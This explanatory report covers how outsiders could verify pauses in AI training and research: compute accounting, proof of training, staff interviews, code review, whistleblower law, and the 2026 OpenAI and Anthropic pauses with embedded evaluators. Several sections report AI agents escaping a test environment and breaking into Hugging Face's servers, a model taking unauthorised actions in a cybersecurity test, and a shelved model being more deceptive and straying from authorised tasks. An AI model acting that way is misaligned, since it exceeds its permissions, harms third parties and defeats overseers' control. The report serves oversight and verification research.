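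The two results rarely match exactly because chips round differently. If the verifier tolerates too little difference, it will accuse honest developers, and if it tolerates too much, a forged record may pass.

Checking a random sample of intervals reduces the computing power the verifier needs. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer invented 50 of them. As with the server racks, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding an invented one. The verifier would have to repeat almost 6% of the training. If the original run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, this would take about 5,900 chips for the same period. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter intervals would reduce this to about 600 chips, because 60 checks would then be enough. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion weights, 10,000 checkpoints would take up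 at least 1.4 petabytes.

The two sides also have to agree on where to do this, because the company won't want to hand over its weights and the verifier can't rely on the company's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The verifier could supply and protect the machines while the company controlled what information left the building. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

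In 2023, Choi and colleagues extended the method with "proof of training data", which tests whether the developer used the data it declared. The developer must choose the starting weights and the order of the data by a random process that the verifier can check, so it can't pick them to suit a forgery. The verifier also tests how well each checkpoint handles examples from the declared data. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have seen recently, so an unexpected result may reveal that the developer added or removed some data.

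These methods have known weaknesses. As with deletion, a developer may be able to forge a training record or write code that behaves differently from how it appears. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes further tests for this, but they target particular tricks, and someone may invent new ones.

A company can also hide work by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needed. If it says a job needed 10,000 chips for a month when it needed only 8,000, it has 2,000 chips free for something else. It might list the same job twice or add calculations that have no effect on the result. If the verifier reran part of such a job, the output could be exactly right without exposing the exaggeration. The verifier therefore also has to look for duplicates and unnecessary operations, and compare the claimed computing with what similar models usually need.

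Researchers have developed several variations since. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training must commit to its whole record before anyone selects the parts to check. A committee then repeats randomly chosen parts, and the company gets paid only if all of them pass. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that can also show that a run did not use a certain dataset. The paper calls an earlier method impractical at scale because it depends on streaming frequent updates to the model's weights.

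Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run, like those proposed for deletion, would remove the need to repeat any of it, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider them too computationally demanding for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on an auditor's test without revealing its weights. Generating this proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, counting only the operations the proof covered. But a test score doesn't show how much computing power was used to train the model, so such a proof can't explain computing power that the company hasn't accounted for.

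### What is ready to use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart broadly agree that people can start checking now, while most of the technical methods need more research:

| Method | When it could be ready | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart | Access for inspectors, and cameras |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | At short notice | Access to staff, and protection for them |
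| Guarantee processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart | New devices, then installation at every site |
| Power sensors and re-running of work | After further research | Up to one sensor per chip, and a cluster both sides trust |
| Secure records made inside the chips | After major improvements in chip security | Possibly the replacement of millions of chips |

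The last method could be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and colleagues expect that it could take several years to develop sufficiently secure guarantee processors and the procedures for using them. Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate applies to only one version and doesn't include installation time.

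*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Harack et al., 2025) also concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. Among other measures, it suggests having volunteer auditors work in physical isolation, so that they can see confidential results without taking them away. This would be unpleasant for the auditors, but it wouldn't require any new chips.

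All three reports were written mainly with rival states in mind. A state might conspire with its own chip makers and cloud providers, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a verifier can't trust any of them. A regulator checking a company in its own country is usually in a better position, because the company probably bought its chips from a manufacturer that has no reason to help it cheat. Existing chip records could therefore be good enough for the regulator, even though a hostile government might be able to forge them.

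### Models too small to show up

Compute accounting works best for the largest training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and notes that much smaller systems may be enough for some specialised military uses. Much smaller systems may also be enough for many commercial capabilities that a company might renounce.

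A generous estimate for training a face recognition model is 10²¹ FLOP. One chip from the example could do that in about a month, and all 100,000 chips together could do the same work in 25 seconds. A power meter on the building could not reveal a job that small among everything else, and a company could run it on a single machine in an office.

A company may also be able to divide a large system into parts that look harmless. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system of several specialised models that each handle a different kind of question. If the company trains the models separately, each run may stay below the threshold. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators look for large numbers of similar runs happening at the same time and ask what each model is for. They expect dividing a system this way would limit how capable it could become, but the company might not need the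 most capable version.

The thresholds will also become less useful as engineers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. A verifier could lower the threshold, but it would then need a more precise account of the company's computing. Even if the company in the example could explain 99.9% of its chips' work over 90 days, the remaining 0.1% would be enough to train about 300 face recognition models.

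## Checking that research has stopped through staff, code and whistleblowers

Some training runs are too small for a power meter to pick out, so a verifier has to look for the people and files behind them. The same goes for most research, which consists largely of small experiments and may never lead to a product.

### Why stopped research is hard to confirm

Customers can see that a product has gone, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of chips. Research is harder to detect because a project may need only a few engineers and a single machine, and there is no inventory of ideas to inspect. A verifier can check whether engineers are still working on a subject, but they will still know what they learned. An engineer who has found a better way to train a model could explain it to a colleague in an afternoon.

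Research that would advance a renounced capability can also serve a permitted purpose. Larkfield, an invented company with 400 staff, makes software for video calls. In January it announced that it had stopped researching and developing emotion recognition, which means inferring people's feelings from their faces or voices. It still works on transcription and on removing background noise. A good noise filter has to preserve a speaker's tone, which conveys emotion. An engineer who measures how well the filter preserves anger might therefore be improving the sound or continuing the renounced project.

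Scher examines a much bigger version of this problem, in which governments ban research that would advance the most capable AI systems and then check one another's compliance. It would help them that this research requires testing many ideas in large experiments, that few people have the necessary skills (perhaps tens of thousands worldwide), and that a criminal ban would deter many of those people. Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

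Larkfield's verifier has few of these advantages. Emotion recognition models are small, many engineers could build one, and breaking a voluntary pledge doesn't carry a prison sentence. But the verifier has a much smaller place to search and can ask Larkfield for a list of everyone who works there.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments, could make research easier or harder to check. Scher points out that agents are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but that monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

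### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups. Some would suit a single company much better than others:

| What the group is for | Mechanisms | Examples | Likely value at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | High for the first two; the others need legal powers |
| Monitoring organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Code review, record-keeping, signed statements from staff | High if Larkfield cooperates |
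| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Reviewing training code and data, allowing only approved models | Low, because the experiments are small |
| Stopping dangerous methods and models from spreading | 3 | Securing algorithms, restricting AI systems that can do research | Very low |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, are not verification in the usual sense, but they could still increase confidence that people are obeying the rules. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated methods such as code review to work best at known organisations, but is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban overall.

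### What an inspector would ask Larkfield for

The inspector would start with a baseline declaration. Suppose Larkfield says that in January it had 12 emotion recognition specialists, three trained models and two collections of labelled faces. The inspector would then ask for records from before and after the announcement and test the innocent explanations for anything suspicious:

| Record | Suspicious finding | Innocent explanation | How to test the explanation |
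|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | New code sorts faces into "happy", "angry" and "sad" | It makes a cartoon avatar copy the user's expression | Trace whether anything except the avatar uses the result |
| Budgets | Larkfield bought 50,000 labelled voice recordings | The labels are words, for transcription | Get the labelling instructions from the supplier |
| Experiment logs | Several models have scores on an old emotion test | An automatic test suite still includes it | See whether anyone used the scores to choose or change a model |
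| Staff moves | Nine of the 12 specialists joined the same new team | The transcription project needed voice experts | Interview them separately and compare their answers with their code |
| AI-agent logs | An agent trained an emotion model overnight | It was working through an old task list | Read its instructions and check whether anyone kept the model |

The experiment logs would probably be the most useful, because engineers measure what they are trying to improve. The same code can have several uses, but a team that tries 40 versions of a model and keeps the one that best recognises anger is working on emotion recognition, even if the project has another name.

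Agent logs could be more complete than an engineer's memory if they include every instruction, command and result. Larkfield would have to preserve them from the day of its announcement, since many systems delete old logs automatically. If only one team's logs were missing, the inspector would ask why.

Scher considers this kind of record-keeping easier to introduce than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence. Larkfield creates the records and could leave some out, so the inspector also needs ways to find work that isn't in them.

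### Interviewing staff

For interviews, the verifier needs a list of current and former staff, the right to choose whom to see, and questions that people can answer from memory, such as what their team measured in March and who asked for it. The verifier should interview people separately, as in weapons inspections. The interviews could reveal a project that appears in none of the records, or clear up a suspicious record in a few minutes.

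Suppose eight of Larkfield's 400 staff know about a hidden project, and the verifier interviews 60 staff at random. The verifier would have about a 73% chance of interviewing at least one of the eight. If each of them would admit to the project only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 46%. The verifier would do better to start with the 12 former specialists and the managers who approve budgets, then add some randomly chosen staff so that Larkfield can't prepare everyone who will be interviewed.

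Interviews pose a moderate risk to secrecy because an engineer may reveal unrelated plans. Larkfield may want its lawyer in the room to prevent this, but people are less likely to admit wrongdoing in front of their employer's lawyer. A neutral observer bound by confidentiality might be a reasonable compromise.

Interviews are ready to use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher also suggests sponsoring research into lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

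A cheaper alternative is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign an attestation that no restricted research is under way or planned. Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary. Larkfield, for example, could pick five people who knew nothing about the project and could sign honestly.

### Reviewing code

Scher describes two kinds of code review. In one, an AI system screens all of an organisation's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. In the other, inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips to see whether it uses new methods. The second kind is meant to catch people who do secret research on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored cluster to apply it. An emotion recognition project wouldn't need a large cluster, so Larkfield's verifier would want the first kind.

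The reviewing system would need access to every repository, including its history. Version control keeps earlier versions of each file, so code deleted in February can usually still be found unless someone rewrote the history. The system could find lists of emotion labels, links to the old face collections, or tests that score a model on recognising anger. It would miss code on an engineer's personal laptop, and could miss a project that named its emotion labels "class 1" to "class 7".

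This approach could protect secrets fairly well. The system could run on Larkfield's own computers and report only which files appear to train an emotion model, and a person would then read only those files. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs in their code, but nobody has yet turned them into a dependable compliance check. The verifier would have to know that the system had checked all the code, that nothing in the code had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

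A signed ledger would help with the first problem. If Larkfield recorded a hash of its code every day, it could not quietly change an old version. The verifier could also test the review by hiding a mock emotion project in a copy of the code.

### Searching under a warrant

With a search warrant, investigators can look for notebooks, private messages and unlisted drives instead of relying on the records that a company hands over. Scher expects secret research to leave written records in many cases, because research is difficult and people benefit from writing down what they have tried.

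A search also damages secrecy more than the other methods do, because a seized laptop may contain years of unrelated work. A court can reduce the harm by limiting the search or by having an independent person remove irrelevant files before investigators see them.

Ordinary search warrants already exist, but investigators have to persuade a judge that someone may have broken the law. Larkfield made its pledge voluntarily, so a breach might not be an offence. If the pledge misled customers, a consumer regulator might be able to demand documents instead. For a treaty, Scher suggests warrants issued by an international judge whom the host country has accepted, but no such system exists for AI research.

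### Why an insider may succeed where inspectors fail

An insider may already know which drive or meeting matters, as the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik knew what happened inside buildings that satellites could photograph only from outside. To use whistleblowers, the verifier needs a secure way for insiders to contact it, protection for them against retaliation and possibly a reward. This could start almost immediately, and would reveal little confidential information if insiders share only what is relevant. Scher cites the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

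Let n be the number of people who know about a hidden project, and q the probability that any one of them reports it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| People who know | Chance of a report in a year if q is 2% | If q is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

The chance also grows with time. With 20 people and a q of 2%, it reaches about 70% after three years.

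A company can lower n by hiding a project's purpose from most of the staff working on it. Larkfield could have 20 people label recordings, clean data and tune models while only five know what the system is for. The chance of a report within a year would then fall from 33% to 10%. As AI agents take over more of the work, a hidden project may need fewer people who understand its purpose, so the agents' logs become more important.

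Fear lowers q, the chance that any one person reports the project, and often lowers it for everyone at once, so people's decisions are not really independent. Suppose a company is equally likely to be open, with a q of 4%, or to have staff so fearful that nobody reports anything. The average q is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 people reports the project is 49%, compared with 87% if they decided independently.

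Companies can also make speaking out expensive. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Silence from staff is only modest evidence of compliance. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield is cheating, and that about 20 people would know if it were. After a year without a report, the verifier should lower its estimate to 14% if each of those people had a 2% chance of reporting the cheating that year, but only to about 19% if each had a 0.2% chance.

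### Whistleblower law for AI staff

California has a general whistleblower law and, since 2025, one specific to AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. A Larkfield engineer might be protected for reporting that the company's pledge deceived customers, but not for reporting only that the company had broken a promise.

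The special law, SB 53, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, which rules out Larkfield. At those companies, staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hidden research on emotion recognition would hardly ever qualify.

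SB 53 gives some strong protections to the people it covers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), which reproduces the statute.

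SB 53 also has serious weaknesses. LawAI points out that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. The law doesn't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. At a company like Larkfield, the people who label faces and voices might well be contractors.

New York's law is broader because it covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

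The United States has no single federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Separate laws cover particular subjects. For example, an employee of a listed company could be protected for reporting that it had lied to investors. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour such laws, consider Grassley's proposal the strongest so far. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still urging Congress to pass the Act.

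The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also protects family members. People can report to their employer or to the authorities, and can go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time.

The EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so an engineer could report that Larkfield was secretly selling it to employers. But the Act exempts most research on products that have not reached the market, so secret research might break Larkfield's pledge without breaking the Act. An engineer who reported such research might still be protected if the project used people's recordings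 unlawfully, because the directive also covers data protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

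The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Eight days later the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

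OpenAI did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specific reasons. The connection comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, though he said talking to METR was his job.

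Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which, by their account, she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they wrote, she reported it within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had discussed with outsiders how AI companies could keep their models possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

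The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke, and the letter is their own defence. Both accounts could be partly true if, for example, Korbak broke a rule that OpenAI had not made clear.

The letter also claims that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because staff who can't tell what is permitted may say nothing. The dispute did not involve a renounced project, but a verifier checking such a project would depend on the same kind of conversations.

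California's SB 53 might not protect those conversations, because it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Larkfield could do this in its pledge by stating that any employee or contractor may tell the verifier anything about emotion recognition, and by naming someone who will answer questions in writing about what else they may share.

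## Evaluators inside AI companies and the training pauses of 2026

A verifier who works alongside a company's engineers can learn a good deal without formal interviews. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit such evaluators in autumn 2026, after each had paused some of its training that summer. Almost everything the public knows about those pauses comes from the two companies.

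The pauses affected two stages of training, and a company can stop one while continuing the other. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the model learns to do whatever scores well.

### OpenAI's pause in August

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what else could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

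By 7 August OpenAI had a second concern. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. The next day, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some internal work on Astra.

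On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying it had paused RL for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment" while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs were also on hold until they could move to more secure systems, but some Astra training already met the new rules and continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. The company had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

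The claim didn't cover pretraining, or RL on experimental models that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI gave the length of the pause but not its dates or the size of the run it was holding back. Someone with a complete record of OpenAI's computing would still have had to ask which jobs the company meant.

OpenAI's own staff could have confirmed the pause, but outsiders could not easily have done so. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were helping OpenAI understand the Hugging Face incident around this time. Their work concerned what the agents had done, not whether training later stopped.

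### The pause that Anthropic disclosed afterwards

On 19 August, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The pause applied to unreleased models, so it did not necessarily affect the products customers were using. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and asked METR to review the incidents. As at OpenAI, reviewing the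 incidents was not the same as confirming the pause.

If the pause lasted more than two weeks, it must have started before 19 August. Yet Axios named only OpenAI as having paused any work. Apparently Anthropic had stopped some of its training, and reporters who follow the company hadn't noticed. Outsiders who can't detect a real pause while it is happening would also struggle to expose a false claim of one, because the company looks much the same from outside either way.

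### OpenAI's autumn halt and the model it shelved

OpenAI halted some of its work again on 20 September, this time for 11 days. A halt that short is hard to confirm afterwards without job records, because a cluster can easily stand idle or do minor work for that long between two large runs. Only people who had access to the records or had worked on the affected projects could have told a deliberate halt from an ordinary gap.

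During this halt, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

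Shelving a model is a product decision. Customers could see whether the model appeared in October, but not whether OpenAI still used it internally or continued to train it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the model did not end development of the series.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a different kind of pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

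Anthropic's existing models remained available. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, RL and inference to safety projects. But the delay applied only to pretraining, not to the rest of the company's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

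StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover to race ahead.

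A whistleblower might well expose a secret pretraining run, but would be much less help in the situation Archimedes described. Everything Anthropic said would be true, so an employee might see nothing to report, even though the company had given up very little by delaying.

A delay is therefore harder to verify than a stop in one respect, because a verifier has to find out both what the company did in November and December and what it would have done otherwise. If the chips or the data for the new model were not going to be ready until January, the announcement was accurate about the schedule, but the company gave up nothing by waiting.

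### How an embedded evaluator could check

METR's staff were already working inside Anthropic when the delay began, so this is the pause that an outsider has had the best chance of confirming. An evaluator in that position could use several kinds of internal evidence:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What could still hide a run |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips | When each job started, how long it ran and how many chips it used | A separate cluster with its own scheduler |
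| Budgets and project plans | When the run was originally due to start | Plans that someone rewrote after the announcement |
| Model registry, the company's list of saved models | A large new model that didn't start from an older one | Models saved outside the registry |
| Records from safety monitoring | Activity in runs that the scheduler's labels don't explain | Runs exempt from monitoring |
| Staff and meetings | What the pretraining team was working on and why | A small team kept apart from everyone else |

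The evaluator would first get the company to define its claim, because "pretraining of our next model" could leave out test runs or further pretraining of an existing model. With a written definition and exact dates, the evaluator could search the scheduler for every job above a certain size and ask what each one was for.

The next step would be to trace the chips set aside for the delayed run. Suppose the company had reserved 60,000 of them. Over six weeks, these could have supplied

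60,000 chips × 42 days × 24 hours ≈ 60 million chip-hours

If the company used the chips for safety tests during that time, it gave up a lot of progress for safety. If it used them for RL on an existing model, the delay was real but may hardly have slowed the company. If the chips had not arrived yet, there was little to delay. The claim could be correct in all three cases, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would care very much which one it was.

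Plans written before the decision are the best evidence of what the company would have done without it. A September schedule with a November start date would support the company's account, especially if emails showed engineers objecting to the change. The evaluator could also interview members of the pretraining team separately about what they had expected to do in November.

Evaluators might be able to check a company's training scheduler against its monitoring records. OpenAI, for example, now requires automated monitoring of all RL training that involves tools for its more capable models. If such a run appeared in the scheduler but not in the monitoring records, it would mean that either the company had broken its own safety rule or someone had mislabelled the run.

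None of this would reveal a run on machines the evaluator didn't know about, which is where compute accounting would have to help. Even a real employee may not have access to everything, since companies often restrict sensitive projects to the people working on them. The evaluator therefore needs the right to report refusals, and to do so publicly. A short report might read:

> Between 15 November and 31 December, two evaluators searched the job records of all four clusters the company had listed. No job that trained a model from scratch used more than 500 chips. A plan dated 2 September gave 15 November as the start date for the delayed run. The chips reserved for that run were used for most of this period for reinforcement learning on an existing model. The company did not let the evaluators see its contract with one cloud provider, so they cannot rule out a run there.

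This report would confirm the delay, let readers judge how much the company gave up by delaying, and identify where the company could still hide a violation. To publish it, though, the evaluator would need permission to discuss how the company used its chips.

### METR at Anthropic

Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in an earlier essay, and in September he described their job in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). They would check that a company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called them the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its rivals did.

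Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

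Confirming a pause would fit the role Amodei described, because a promise to delay training is a commitment. METR's main published task at Anthropic, assessing risks, is narrower. Anthropic also gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. An evaluator would need that information to show that a training run did not take place, so METR might be able to confirm the delay but not publish the proof.

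### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme looked much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

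Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the six will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

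METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI, one to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and one to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of both plans. Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

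| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators may publish | Whether the work covers a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Their own conclusions, after any redactions | Possibly, as a check on commitments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, including what they couldn't assess | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Their own findings, after any redactions | At most for one training run |
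| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of its team for six weeks | Independent findings on OpenAI's tests | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Some findings, though most of the work is for OpenAI | No |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from all four organisations' reports and ask the organisations to delay publication. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

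METR could learn something about OpenAI's pauses by accident. It will be able to see saved versions of the model from the largest RL run, and these versions are probably dated. If the run was in progress during one of the pauses, METR might notice a gap in the dates, or the lack of one. But METR has access only to that run, so it couldn't establish that OpenAI had stopped the others.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would make it particularly difficult to verify a pause. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a supposedly paused run never stopped, and the evaluator has no access to the scheduler. Apollo could publish the statement only if OpenAI attested to it, which would expose OpenAI's own false claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain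 how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and an attestation lets the company correct them. It would do less harm if evaluators could check what they heard against a wide range of records. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn may also have made staff more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

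### The dispute over Apollo's access

An open letter in September had already addressed the conditions on which evaluators get access. At the end of that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

On 4 December, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said the limits might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. Researchers from Nightingale agreed that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

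OpenAI's published position in November was that it would base each assessor's access on what the evaluation needed, which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI promised only "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage of Apollo's work. A company and its evaluator could honestly disagree about what is relevant, and a company could also use such wording to withhold something awkward.

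The public terms don't establish whether OpenAI broke the agreement. But the complaint shows why the right to report limits on access matters, a right Apollo Research had described as essential to the agreement. Without that right, Apollo might have published an inconclusive report months later, and readers could have taken its failure to find a problem as reassurance.

### What METR could and could not judge

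METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models before METR staff began working inside the company. Those reviews give some idea of how much an outsider can learn from privileged access.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Even with unpublished material from the company, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

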